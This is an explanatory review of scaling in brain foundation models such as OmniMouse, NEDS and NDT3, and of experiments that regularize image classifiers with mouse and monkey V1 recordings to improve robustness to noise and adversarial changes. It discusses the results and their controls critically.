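Model size mattered less for predicting neurons. With all 323 sessions, going from 5 to 80 million parameters raised the four neural scores in the table by 0.01 to 0.03. Increasing to 300 million added at most 0.01, and the training curves flattened or showed overfitting. Behaviour decoding improved more, from 0.69 to 0.77 at 80 million parameters, then fell to 0.76 at 300 million. Willeke and colleagues think longer training might have helped with decoding, since the models had not fully converged on that task.

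A larger model beat a smaller one only after training on a minimum number of recording sessions, and its lead then grew with more data. Willeke and colleagues conclude that a lack of data limits today's models of mouse visual cortex more than their size does. They regard the number of parameters as the main driver of progress in language modelling, where text is plentiful.

The figure of 80 million parameters roughly covers the central layers, while the shared network as a whole has 115 million. Another 779 million parameters store the identities of individual neurons, sessions and mice, and this number is the same for every model size. The levelling-off therefore applies to the shared part of the model, which is the only part that could carry over to another task.

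Willeke and colleagues also tested the 80-million-parameter model on Sensorium, a competition in predicting the responses of mouse visual cortex. They froze its shared weights and fitted only the neuron and mouse identities to the competition data. It scored 0.313 on ordinary videos and 0.274 on unfamiliar types of stimulus, while a 5-million-parameter model trained only on the ten competition mice scored 0.295 and 0.263. When they averaged the predictions of five models of each size, both sizes scored 0.327 on ordinary videos, and the small models did slightly better on unfamiliar stimuli (0.293 against 0.288). Averaging five small models therefore made up for hundreds of additional sessions, at least while the large model's shared weights stayed frozen.

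### Models trained without the stimulus

Other brain foundation models learn from neural activity and behaviour without the picture or video that the animal saw. *A Unified, Scalable Framework for Neural Population Decoding* (2023) introduced POYO, which decodes monkeys' movements from the spikes of their neurons. The paper compared one model trained on 100 sessions with 100 models trained on one session each. The joint model did better on average, even when it had the same number of layers as the single-session models, and it helped most for sessions with few trials.

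Its successor, POYO+, also works with calcium imaging and handles several decoding tasks at once, including identifying a pattern's orientation from the neurons' responses to it. According to Willeke and colleagues, POYO+ used about 100,000 neurons, more than any other model before OmniMouse that decodes behaviour from single cells, but its developers did not study scaling extensively. When Willeke and colleagues trained POYO+ on the same eight sessions as OmniMouse, POYO+ averaged 0.55 on behaviour decoding and OmniMouse averaged 0.59, although POYO+ was slightly better at decoding running speed.

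POYO+ only decodes, but NEDS, the model introduced in *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), predicts neural activity from behaviour as well as behaviour from neural activity. Training sometimes hides one of the two and has the model predict it from the other, and sometimes hides random pieces of both. The data came from the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that train mice on one standard task, turning a wheel to move a striped pattern to the centre of a screen. Electrodes recorded 27,380 neurons in 225 brain regions.

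Zhang and colleagues trained NEDS on 73 mice and then adapted it to ten others, using 70% of each new mouse's trials. It predicted neural activity 24% better and decoded behaviour 4–11% better than models trained on one mouse alone. It also decoded behaviour 1–13% better than POYO+. Some of the gain over the single-mouse models may come from model size rather than data, because the pooled model had about 12 million parameters in its main network and the single-mouse models had about 3 million. The OmniMouse table avoids this problem by keeping model size fixed.

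NEDS stores a list of numbers for each neuron, and a simple classifier could use it to tell which of five brain regions the neuron belonged to with 83% accuracy. NEDS's own training data contained no region labels. However, the classifier was trained on some neurons from the ten new mice and tested on others from the same mice, so this result doesn't show that the numbers mean the same thing in every animal.

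### When extra recordings do not help

Pooling can fail if the recordings are too different. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose someone records two noisy neurons, one that fires when the arm moves left and one that fires when it moves right. A model has to learn which is which, and recordings from other animals can't help, however many there are.

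NDT3, a model that decodes movement from electrode recordings, was trained on up to 2,000 hours of data from more than 30 monkeys and people, then adapted to eight new datasets. Pretraining helped on average, and the best results required both the full data and a larger model, with 350 million parameters instead of 45 million. The advantage disappeared with about 1.5 hours of data from the new task. Models kept improving with more data from the task itself, so they had not simply reached the noise ceiling.

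The source of the data mattered more than the amount. In one experiment, a model already had 1.5 hours of recordings from the test sessions, mainly from one monkey. Adding 200 hours from more than ten other monkeys did not improve prediction, while adding 200 hours from the same monkey improved it slightly.

Part of the problem was that NDT3 receives its input as electrode channels in a fixed order. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the channels in one monkey's recordings, those recordings became about as useful as data from a different monkey. OmniMouse and POYO+ instead learn an identity for each neuron, but they need data from every new animal to do so.

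In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, a monkey pushed on a device in eight directions to move a cursor. Neighbouring directions evoke similar activity in the motor cortex, so the eight directions form a ring. Ye and colleagues built this structure into a simple linear decoder, which predicted five of the directions roughly correctly after training on the other three. NDT3 mostly predicted one of the three directions it had already learned, and pretraining helped only a little, mainly for directions between those three. After 2,000 hours of neural recordings, the model still lacked an inductive bias that a researcher could write down by hand. Ye and colleagues leave open whether the data or the training method was at fault, but they consider it unlikely that scaling up this type of model will be enough to fix the problem.

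Jiang, Chen and colleagues also found, in *Data Heterogeneity Limits the Scaling Effect of Pretraining Neural Data Transformers*, that pretraining on more recording sessions improved predictions of neural activity less when the sessions came from different brain regions. Even on tasks where performance rose steadily with more data, some sessions were much more useful than others. Models pretrained on as few as five selected sessions outperformed models pretrained on all 84.

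*Not All Sessions Are Equal*, a later version of the study, explains that the selection method relies on how well models do after fine-tuning on single sessions. Five sessions chosen at random might do much worse. The later version also only recommends re-examining earlier reports of benefits from pooling, which the first version had called possibly premature. OmniMouse gives some reason for this more cautious wording, since its scores kept rising up to 323 sessions. However, those sessions all came from the visual cortex and from similar experiments, which removes one of the main differences that Jiang and colleagues blamed.

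Gains also shrank as training data increased in *iBrain* (2026), which combined spikes with recordings from electrodes inside the skull that pick up many neurons at once. Increasing the data from 500 to 7,160 hours raised the share of variance explained from 0.882 to 0.914 on one benchmark and from 0.887 to 0.903 on another, with smaller gains beyond 2,000 hours. *iBrain* suggests this is because another hour from the same person doing the same thing adds little new information. Willeke and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their own data. The advantage of their largest models grew more slowly on tasks with video, possibly because the mice had not watched a wide enough variety of videos.

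### Transfer between animals across the brain

*BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test of whether pretrained models transfer to new animals. It uses more than 600 hours of electrode recordings from 139 mice and 276 brain regions, all made during the International Brain Laboratory's wheel-turning task. Models pretrain on recordings from 126 mice, and the other 13 mice are reserved for testing. The tests fall into three groups: decoding behaviour, predicting neural activity and identifying a neuron's brain region.

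In the behaviour test, a model adapts to the start of each new recording and then predicts the mouse's behaviour in the last 40%. This is difficult because the electrodes can shift during a recording, which lasts about 1.4 hours on average. POYO+ ranked first overall. It identified the mouse's choice with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for the best model trained on one session and 50% for guessing. It was also clearly better at predicting licking. For whisker movement, however, an ordinary convolutional network trained on a single session did slightly better, explaining 38.9% of the variance against 38.0% for POYO+.

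For neural activity, the best pretrained model beat the best single-session model on both tasks, but a different one won each time. The scores give the fraction of deviance explained, a counterpart of explained variance for spike counts:

| Model | Pretrained on other mice | Predicting hidden neurons | Forecasting 200 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MtM | Yes | 0.191 | 0.131 |
| NDT-Stitch | Yes | 0.157 | 0.177 |
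| LFADS | No | 0.176 | 0.144 |
| NDT | No | 0.132 | 0.158 |

MtM was pretrained mostly to predict the activity of hidden neurons, and it was the best model at that task. But it was worse at forecasting than both models without pretraining, so the benefit of training on recordings from 126 mice depended heavily on the pretraining task.

Identifying brain regions was the strictest test, because the classifiers received no region labels from the test mice. With ten broad regions to choose from, POYO+ scored at most 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the two models pretrained to predict neural activity stayed below 0.19. A simple baseline using only the time intervals between a neuron's spikes reached 0.52. The best method, NuCLR, scored 0.65, but it is trained specifically to learn features that identify a neuron. Zhang and colleagues reported 83% for NEDS, though on a different scale and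 with only five regions. The contrast still suggests that separating regions within a set of mice is much easier than finding a description that holds for new mice.

BrainWideBench covers a broader range of brain regions than OmniMouse, but its mice have less varied experience because they all do the same task. Andre and colleagues also point out that BrainWideBench covers one species and one recording method.

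### New abilities and ordinary AI tasks

Willeke and colleagues suggest that larger and richer datasets might give brain models qualitatively new abilities, as happened with language models. They saw OmniMouse improve steadily but gain no new ability. One of their own results counts against the analogy. They say that harder tasks can benefit more from scale in language models. But when they made OmniMouse's prediction tasks harder by giving it less neural activity to work from, larger models gained no more on the hard versions than on the easy ones.

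The analogy with language models also depends on the variety of the data. Language models learned from text on nearly every subject, whereas the mice in these experiments mostly watched a screen or repeated one task. Willeke and colleagues call for richer tasks and more varied stimuli, and the results on redundancy support that recommendation. Such a dataset might produce something new, but 323 sessions of mouse vision give little basis for predicting what, or how much data it would take.

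These studies tested their models only on tasks involving neural activity, behaviour or anatomy, not on ordinary AI tasks such as labelling photographs. Most of the models could not label photographs without major changes, because they take neural activity or behaviour as input and cannot process images. POYO+, for example, decodes the orientation of a pattern from the activity of an animal's neurons.

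Researchers could test OmniMouse because it contains a vision network trained only on recordings from mice. They could detach that network, train a simple classifier on its output, and compare the results with those from an identical network trained on shuffled recordings. The network would be at a disadvantage on most photographs because it takes greyscale images of only 36 by 64 pixels.

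## Regularizing an image classifier with mouse visual cortex

In 2019, several years before OmniMouse, Li and colleagues trained a network to classify photographs while using mouse recordings to make its representations of images resemble those in mouse V1. Nobody had previously used recordings from thousands of single neurons to change how a classifier processes images.

Li and colleagues chose mice because genetic tools let researchers image thousands of a mouse's neurons at once. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper objected that mice are "pretty much blind". The team conceded that primates have more sophisticated vision, but pointed out that sight is still one of a mouse's main senses.

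### From recordings to a similarity matrix

The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Li and colleagues shrank them to 64 by 36 pixels and removed the colour, because mice are not sensitive to the colours that matter to people.

The 100 pictures that the mice saw repeatedly showed how reliable each neuron was. To give noisy neurons less influence, Li and colleagues multiplied the responses of neuron a by a weight,

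w_a = σ_a / η_a,

where σ_a² is the neuron's signal variance and η_a² its noise variance. A neuron with equal signal and noise gets a weight of 1, and a neuron with four times as much noise variance as signal variance gets 0.5. Since the weight applies to both pictures in a comparison, halving it cuts the neuron's influence to a quarter.

The weighted responses to picture i form a list of numbers rᵢ, one for each neuron. Li and colleagues subtracted the average list r̄ over all pictures and scaled the result to length 1:

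eᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / ‖rᵢ − r̄‖.

The similarity of pictures i and j is then

S_ij = eᵢ · eⱼ.

It is 1 if both pictures shift the population's activity away from its average in the same direction, 0 if the two directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Apart from the weighting, centring and scaling, this is the quantity K that determines a simple learner's bias in Bordelon and Pehlevan's analysis, so copying it makes sense.

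The similarities also seem to be a property of V1 rather than of the particular neurons recorded. Li and colleagues compared the similarities for the 100 repeated pictures across scans, which covered different neurons, days and mice. The values varied much less between scans than between repeats of one picture within a scan.

The other 5,000 pictures were each shown only once, and similarities computed from single responses were too noisy. Li and colleagues therefore trained an encoding model, a small three-layer convolutional network, to predict each neuron's response from the picture and the mouse's running speed, pupil size and eye position. They computed the similarities from these predicted responses, giving less weight to neurons that the model predicted poorly.

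They checked the result with the 100 repeated pictures. Similarities from single responses had a correlation of 0.39 with the averages over repeats, while similarities from the model had a correlation of 0.73. The model always gives the same output for the same input, so its predictions contain no random noise. It can also separate the effect of the picture from the effects of running and eye movements.

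The final target was a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000 similarities, averaged over eight scans. It contains about 12.5 million distinct pairs of pictures.

### The similarity loss

The classifier was a ResNet18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, and its task was to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories. At each training step it first received a batch of CIFAR-10 photographs and then a batch of pairs of the pictures that the mice had seen. The photographs produced an ordinary classification loss. For each pair, Li and colleagues computed the similarity of the network's own activity in the same way as for the neurons, and added the loss

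L_similarity = [arctanh(S_ij^network) − arctanh(S_ij^neural)]².

The inverse hyperbolic tangent, arctanh, stretches the range from −1 to 1 over the whole number line. It barely changes values near 0 but spreads out values near 1 and −1. Suppose two pictures have a similarity of 0.6 in the mouse and 0.2 in the network. Then arctanh(0.6) ≈ 0.693 and arctanh(0.2) ≈ 0.203, so the loss is (0.693 − 0.203)² ≈ 0.24. If the similarities were 0.95 and 0.55, the gap would still be 0.4, but the loss would be about 1.47. The loss therefore penalizes the network most for separating pictures that look almost the same to the mouse.

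The main experiments gave the similarity loss a weight of α = 20. If every pair in a batch were as far off as in the first example, the similarity loss would add 4.8 to the total loss. A network that assigns equal probability to ten categories has a classification loss of 2.3, so the similarity loss was a strong constraint, at least early in training.

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a network corresponds to V1, so Li and colleagues computed the similarity at five layers spread through the network and took a weighted average, using learned weights that had to add up to 1. Almost all the weight ended up on a single layer, usually the network's fifth. The mouse data thus constrained one early stage of the classifier but not how the later layers processed its output.

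Li and colleagues thought matching similarities was stricter than making the classifier predict each neuron's response. A linear readout can rescale and combine a network's features to fit the neurons' responses, even if the network's similarities are quite different from the brain's.

### Robustness to noise and attacks

Li and colleagues tested the classifiers on photographs with random noise added to the pixels. At the highest noise level, the network with the mouse data classified about 50% of them correctly, while the same network without any regularizer classified about 20% correctly. Guessing would give 10%. The benefit increased steadily as they raised α. The mouse data slightly reduced accuracy on clean photographs.

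They trained two kinds of control network. For one, they shuffled the similarity matrix so that its values no longer belonged to the right pairs of pictures. For the other, they took the similarities from a layer of VGG19, a network already trained on ImageNet, choosing the layer that earlier research had found to be most like V1. Both controls made the classifier more resistant to noise, but less than the mouse data did. After the reviewers asked for tests beyond one dataset and one network, Li and colleagues also trained a larger network, ResNet34, on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100. The mouse data again worked better than either the shuffled matrix or no regularizer.

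To measure adversarial robustness, they searched for the smallest change to each of 1,000 test photographs that would make the network misclassify it. The table gives the median size of that change, so higher is better. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, and L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

| Source of the regularizer | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
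| VGG19 features | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The mouse data gave the best score on both measures, but the shuffled matrix produced much of the same gain. On L∞, the mouse similarities raised the unregularized network's score by 0.0009 and the shuffled ones raised it by 0.0005, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on which pictures were similar in the mouse data.

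The gain was also small in absolute terms. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0034 is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Adversarial training, in which a network practises on attacked images, reached 0.029 on L∞, more than eight times as much. Li and colleagues defend their method by arguing that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and protects mainly against the kind of change the network practised on, whereas their method was not designed for any particular attack. They later ran more attacks on newer versions of the networks and again found that the mouse data helped on L∞ and on L1, the sum of all the pixel changes.

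Random noise and adversarial changes are narrow tests of generalization. One reviewer wanted more meaningful tests, such as rotating an object in three dimensions or changing the lighting, and asked what the mouse matrix contained that an ordinary network lacked. Li and colleagues mention preliminary improvements in transfer to new kinds of images and in learning from few examples, which tests a prior more directly, but they give no numbers.

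### The role of the predictive model

When Li and colleagues computed the similarities directly from the recorded responses, without the predictive model, the classifier did not become as robust to noise. Every success with the mouse data therefore depended on similarities estimated by a small convolutional network.

Li and colleagues blame noise in the recordings, which they think hid useful structure that the model made visible. The increase in correlation from 0.39 to 0.73 is good evidence for this, because it shows that the model's similarities are closer to how the mouse's neurons respond on average.

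But the predictive model also has its own biases. A convolutional network tends to give similar outputs for similar images even before it has learned much, and strong regularization makes its responses smoother still. Part of the benefit could have come from this smoothness, and the shuffle control cannot rule that out. Li and colleagues suggest viewing the shuffled matrix as the output of a badly trained predictive model, but such a model still responds to the content of the images, while shuffling removes all connection with them. A better control would use similarities from the same predictive model, either fitted to shuffled neural responses or left with random weights.

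Later research gives some reason for caution about similarities from such models. In *Beyond Single Neurons*, Liscai, Luconi and colleagues (2025) tested whether digital twins of mouse visual cortex reproduce the activity of the whole population. They split this activity into independent patterns, ranked the patterns by their share of the variance, and measured how fast the variance fell with rank. The faster it falls, the more smoothly the activity changes as the picture changes. For natural images, the variance fell with an exponent of 1.04 in real mice but only 0.82 in the twin, so small changes to a picture can alter the twin's activity too abruptly. The problem remained with more reliable neurons, a different dataset and a different architecture.

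Dropout, a regularizer that switches off random units during training, did help. A dropout rate of 0.4 raised the exponent to 1.06, but predictions of single neurons got somewhat worse. Li and colleagues had also regularized their model heavily, so its similarities may have been closer to the mouse's than the twin's were. If so, some of the smoothness one would hope to get from the brain came from ordinary machine learning regularization.

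Models that predict neural activity about equally well can still differ in how accurately a stimulus can be decoded from their features. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) trained eight models of mouse V1 on the same recordings. Two of them had almost equal prediction scores (0.527 and 0.533), but a simple classifier identified the orientation of a striped pattern with 78% accuracy from one model's features and 61% from the other's.

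### A preference for coarse structure

Li and colleagues said in 2019 that they did not know which aspect of the neural representation made the classifier more robust. They called this the most important question, and added that an answer might let engineers train networks on the underlying principle without making recordings.

Four years later, much of the same team offered an explanation in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023), arguing that the classifier had inherited a preference for low spatial frequencies. Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. Low frequencies carry the broad layout of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. Pixel noise and the changes that fool ordinary networks are mostly high-frequency, so a network that relies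 on the broad layout should be harder to disturb.

Several results suggest that the mouse data made the network rely more on coarse features. The strongest patterns in the mouse similarity matrix corresponded to coarse features of the pictures. Across 15 kinds of image corruption, the mouse data helped most against high-frequency ones such as pixel noise, and less against fog or changes in contrast. Successful attacks on the regularized network also required coarser changes. Half of their power lay below a frequency of 0.316, compared with 0.442 for attacks on the unregularized network, on a scale where a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next has a frequency of 0.5.

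In the most direct test, Li and colleagues made hybrid images from the low frequencies of one picture, such as a ship, and the high frequencies of another, such as a dog, and checked which one the network recognized. They moved the boundary between low and high frequencies to find the point at which the network chose the two pictures equally often. On a scale from 0 to 1, this point was 0.528 for the ordinary network and 0.371 for the one regularized with mouse data, so the regularized network needed a much smaller range of low frequencies to recognize the picture they came from.

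The follow-up also reported a larger gain in adversarial robustness. The average change needed to fool the network rose from 1.34 to 3.09 steps out of 255. These values are not comparable with those from 2019, because the attack now had to produce a particular wrong answer rather than any wrong answer. The only baseline was an unregularized network, so the comparison does not show how much a shuffled matrix would have improved robustness.

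If the benefit comes from coarse image structure, a network should be able to get it without mouse data. Li and colleagues put a fixed blurring step in front of an ordinary ResNet18 and trained it on colour CIFAR-10 photographs. With a moderate blur, it was about as robust as several networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks or corruptions. Too much blur made it worse. They could not include the mouse-regularized network in this comparison because it was trained on greyscale images, so the experiment doesn't show whether blurring fully replaces the mouse data.

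The bias towards coarse structure that the classifier gets from the mouse depends on both the mouse's eyesight and the size of the images on the screen. Neurons in mouse V1 respond best to about 0.04 cycles of light and dark per degree of the visual field. The images were about 67.5 degrees tall, so the preferred pattern had about 2.7 cycles per image height. If the images had been half as tall, the figure would have been 1.35 cycles. In monkeys, which see finer detail, it was 16.3 cycles, and the shift towards low frequencies was much weaker.

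The newest test suggests that this explanation is incomplete, at least for human data. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examined classifiers aligned with human fMRI recordings. The more robust classifiers relied more on low frequencies (rank correlation 0.87). To test whether this preference caused the robustness, Shao and colleagues trained new networks without brain data, scrambling everything except the low frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. The new networks shifted much further towards low frequencies than the brain-aligned ones had, but they gained only a little robustness and became hardly any more similar to the human brain.

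Shao and colleagues conclude that the preference for low frequencies is mostly a by-product of learning a more human-like representation. Their result does not transfer directly to the mouse. Their brain-aligned networks shifted only slightly towards low frequencies, whereas mouse V1 data caused a large shift, so the shift could explain more of the robustness in the mouse case. They also filtered only the training images, and found no benefit. A blurring layer in front of a network blurs the test images too, which weakens a high-frequency attack before the network processes it.

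### Similarities computed from pixels

In 2024 other researchers kept the similarity loss and most of the 2019 training procedure, but computed the target similarities from the pictures themselves instead of from mouse neurons. They wrote each picture as a list of pixel values, subtracted the mean, scaled the list to length 1 and multiplied it with the list for another picture. Li and colleagues had applied essentially the same calculation to neurons.

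They then simplified the target further by setting similarities above a threshold to 1, those below minus the threshold to −1, and the rest to 0. For CIFAR-10 they used a threshold of 0.8, so two pictures counted as similar only if their layouts of light and dark matched very closely. Training on this target therefore teaches the network little more than to represent such near matches similarly and most other pictures differently.

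The main experiment again used a ResNet18, greyscale CIFAR-10 images and 5,000 ImageNet images, which gave about 12 million pairs. The researchers set the weight α to 10 and trained seven networks from different random starting points. They also fitted new predictive models to the mouse recordings from 2019 to compare the results with neural regularization.

The pixel target improved robustness as much as the neural one. The networks became more resistant to three kinds of random noise, to adversarial changes designed for a different network, and to an attack that uses only the network's decisions. The researchers accepted a loss of up to a tenth of the accuracy on clean images. Using only 100 or 1,000 of the 5,000 pictures still made the network noticeably more robust, and as few as four pairs per training step were enough. The method also worked on CIFAR-100, handwritten digits and pictures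 of clothing.

The pixel target helped less against some attacks and corruptions, and specialized defences remained much stronger. The researchers chose α and the threshold partly by checking that the network became more robust, which biases the comparison with an unregularized network toward a positive result. That choice is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the improvement appeared across several datasets and types of disturbance.

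Like the networks trained on mouse data, those trained on pixel similarities did best against high-frequency corruptions, and the changes that fooled them were coarser than those that fooled ordinary networks. This makes sense because natural photographs vary most at low frequencies, so two of them have similar pixels mainly when their broad areas of light and dark coincide. Mouse V1 responds most to patterns with a few cycles per picture, so it must group photographs in a roughly similar way.

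These results weaken the claim that the 2019 experiment transferred a prior from a brain, but they do not refute every version of it. The real mouse similarities worked better than the shuffled ones, so the classifier did acquire, through neural recordings, a bias that it would not have learned from the classification task alone. But a few lines of code that compare pixels can supply a bias that is just as effective on these tests, so the experiment no longer shows that the recordings were necessary, or that the useful part of the bias was a product of evolution or of the mouse's experience.

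The VGG19 control from 2019 no longer seems to exclude this kind of explanation. Image similarities from VGG19 did worse than those from the mouse, but VGG19 now looks like a weak alternative to compare against. A network trained on ImageNet may have the same bias toward fine texture that makes ordinary classifiers fragile, and its similarities would then pass this weakness on. Pixel similarities are much cruder but do not have this problem.

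Other work also increases robustness without training on neural recordings. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) reports that networks that match monkey V1 more closely tend to be more robust, and its title describes the reverse, that making a network robust brings it closer to V1. In *Mice to Machines*, Qazi, Jalil and Iqbal (2026) added a layer to image classifiers that normalizes activity in a way inspired by excitatory and inhibitory neurons in visual cortex, and found that the classifiers were more robust to shifts in the data. Li and colleagues had hoped for something close to this in 2019, when they wrote of building in a principle rather than collecting more recordings.

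An experiment could still support a stronger claim by removing from the mouse similarity matrix everything that pixel similarity can predict and regularizing a classifier with the remainder. If this classifier outperformed one regularized with a shuffled version of the remainder, the mouse data would have contributed something that the images alone do not contain. V1 may be a poor place to look for this contribution, because its responses are still closely tied to the image. Li and colleagues expected more from areas further along the visual pathway, where the brain has processed the image more and pixel similarity would be a much worse substitute for neural similarity.

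## Co-training on monkey primary visual cortex

Three experiments from 2019 to 2022 regularized image classifiers with recordings from macaque V1 instead of mouse V1. *Improved object recognition using neural networks* (Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues, 2019) matched the network's similarities between pictures to those in the recordings, as Li and colleagues did with mice the same year. Safarani and colleagues trained a network to predict each neuron's response as a second task. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues, 2022) reused Federer and colleagues' recordings with a more flexible loss, deep canonical correlation analysis.

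| | Federer and colleagues | Safarani and colleagues | Pirlot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 3 anaesthetized macaques | 2 awake macaques | Same 3 macaques as Federer |
| V1 neurons | 392 | 458 | Same recordings as Federer |
| Pictures shown to the animals | 270 | 24,075 | 956, including striped gratings |
| Network | CORnet-Z | VGG-19 | CORnet-Z |
| Image task | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet in greyscale | CIFAR-100 |
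| Neural loss | Similarity matching | Response prediction | Deep canonical correlation |
| Main gain | Accuracy from 46.5% to 49.7% | Robustness score from 100% to 118% | Accuracy from 47.4% to 52.3% |
| With scrambled recordings | Almost the same accuracy | Robustness score of 98% | Accuracy within 0.4 points |

The gains have three competing explanations. The network may have acquired V1's visual code, that is, the features V1 responds to and therefore which images it treats as similar. It may have acquired only the statistics of V1 activity, such as how strongly and how variably neurons fire. Or any extra constraint on training might help, in which case the data used as a constraint need not come from a brain. Only the visual code would count as a prior about the visual world.

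A shuffle control removes the visual code but keeps V1's statistics, so it tests whether the code matters. Separating the effect of those statistics from that of regularization in general also requires controls that use random numbers, some with V1's statistics and some without.

### Similarities from anaesthetized monkeys

Federer and colleagues used public data from an earlier neuroscience experiment, in which monkeys saw each picture for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded about 39 neurons at a time. For every pair of pictures, they computed the cosine similarity between the neurons' responses to the two pictures and averaged it over ten recording sessions. They then trained CORnet-Z, a small network with four blocks named after successive visual areas, with a loss term that penalized squared differences between the monkeys' similarities and those in the network's first block.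 They applied this term only during the first 10 of 100 passes through the training images, but applying it throughout gave a similar improvement.

An ordinary change to the training also produced some of the 3.2-point gain. With Adam, a different algorithm for adjusting the weights, the network reached 49.2% without any brain data, and the brain data then added only 0.9 points.

The scrambled control shuffled each neuron's responses across the pictures separately. Accuracy was almost as high as with the real data. Random numbers with the mean and spread of the V1 responses did a little worse, and random numbers with a mean about ten times too high did worst. The network's mistakes showed the same pattern. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 categories into 20 broader ones, such as small mammals, and confusing a hamster with a mouse is a milder error than confusing it with a skyscraper. The share of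 errors that fell within the correct broader category was 22.8% without a neural loss, 23.9% with real data and 23.9% with scrambled data.

Federer and colleagues concluded that the statistics of the activity matter, though not the exact responses. But the random numbers with the wrong mean are a poor test of this. Unlike Li and colleagues, they did not subtract the average response before computing similarities. For independent random numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the similarity of two different pictures is then about

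μ² / (μ² + σ²).

With the V1 values (μ = 0.495, σ = 0.582) this comes to 0.42, and with the higher mean (μ = 5) it comes to 0.99. The V1-like target therefore favours representing any two pictures as clearly different, while the high-mean target favours representing all pictures as nearly identical, which is bad for a classifier. The high-mean target's poor result does not show that V1's statistics are special, since any target that keeps pictures moderately far apart might have worked.

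Another of their observations fits this reading. The more weight they gave the neural loss, the more the activity of the first block varied from picture to picture. Accuracy at first rose with this variation, but peaked when the neural term was a tenth the size of the classification term and then fell.

The loss also had to act early in the network. Applying it to the third block brought accuracy slightly below that of the ordinary network, and applying it to the fourth lowered accuracy a lot. This could mean that V1 data belong in a V1-like layer, but a constraint that pushes all pictures apart would harm the later layers of a classifier even if it didn't come from V1 data, because those layers have to bring different pictures of the same category together.

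### Predicting responses as a second task

Safarani and colleagues attached a readout like the digital twin's to an early layer of VGG-19. The readout predicts each neuron's spike count, while the later layers classify the picture. The layers below the readout learn from both tasks.

Li and colleagues argued that predicting neural responses through a linear readout constrains a network less than matching similarities does. Suppose a layer has two units, one driven by edges and one by texture, and all the recorded neurons respond only to edges. One picture evokes the activity (1, 10) and another evokes (−1, 10). A readout with weights (1, 0) predicts the neurons perfectly, so the neural loss is zero. But the network's responses to the two pictures are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 99/101 ≈ 0.98, while the neurons' responses are opposite, with a similarity of −1. A similarity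 loss would heavily penalize this mismatch.

More generally, if h is the layer's activity and A is any invertible matrix, a linear readout can predict the neurons equally well from h and from Ah. But the similarity of two pictures with activities h and h′ changes from h·h′ to (Ah)·(Ah′), and in Bordelon and Pehlevan's analysis, a simple learner's bias depends on these similarities. Training the shared layers to predict V1's responses therefore ensures that they contain the information in those responses, but not that this information dominates the similarities. Safarani and colleagues used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, throughout. This makes the layers somewhat less likely to represent that information only faintly, because a readout needs large weights to amplify a faint feature.

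The freedom a readout gives the layer is also an advantage, because the layer can keep other features that the classifier needs. A similarity loss forces the whole layer to resemble the few dozen neurons that happened to be near the electrodes, and Pirlot and colleagues point out that these neurons cover only part of the visual field.

Like Li and colleagues, Safarani and colleagues first trained a predictive model on the recordings. They used it to generate V1 responses to all 100,000 training images of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories, and co-trained the network on the labels and these responses. The balance between the two losses was learned during training.

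They then tested the network on 14 kinds of image corruption that were not used in training. For each kind, they divided its accuracy by that of an ordinary VGG-19, then averaged the 14 ratios to get a robustness score. The co-trained network scored 118%. It did better on 9 of the 14 corruptions, mostly noise, blur and digital effects such as pixelation, but showed no overall benefit on weather effects such as fog. Accuracy on clean images fell from 49.3% to 46.3%.

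An average of ratios can exaggerate a gain. If accuracy rises from 5% to 10% under one corruption and falls from 40% to 36% under another, the score is 145%, although average accuracy rises only from 22.5% to 23%.

Safarani and colleagues also checked that co-training can transfer robustness. They trained one network on corrupted images, then co-trained a second network on the first one's responses to clean images. The second network became nearly as robust as the first, even though it was never trained on corrupted images. So when co-training on the monkey data doesn't improve robustness, as with fog, the method is probably not the cause.

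### Scrambled responses and the amount of neural data

With scrambled responses, the robustness score was 98%, slightly below that of the ordinary network. This is the best evidence in the three experiments for a transferred visual code. It is much clearer than the result of Federer and colleagues, but the two controls are not equivalent. If the responses are unrelated to the pictures, the best prediction for a new picture is each neuron's average response, which the readout can produce from a constant without using the shared layers. A scrambled similarity target, by contrast, still pushes the network's representations of different pictures apart.

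Accuracy on clean images fell by 4.6 points with the scrambled responses, so they did disturb the training. The control therefore shows that disturbance alone does not make a network robust. It does not show whether some other orderly target, such as the output of simple edge filters, would work as well as V1. Safarani and colleagues note that another team's network, with a hand-built simulation of V1 as its first stage, was also weakest on weather effects, which hints that another target might work as well.

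Training on the recorded responses instead of the generated ones gave a score of 109%. The benefit therefore did not depend entirely on a predictive model, unlike in the mouse experiment. Safarani and colleagues think the generated responses worked better because they contain no noise and cover 100,000 pictures instead of 24,000.

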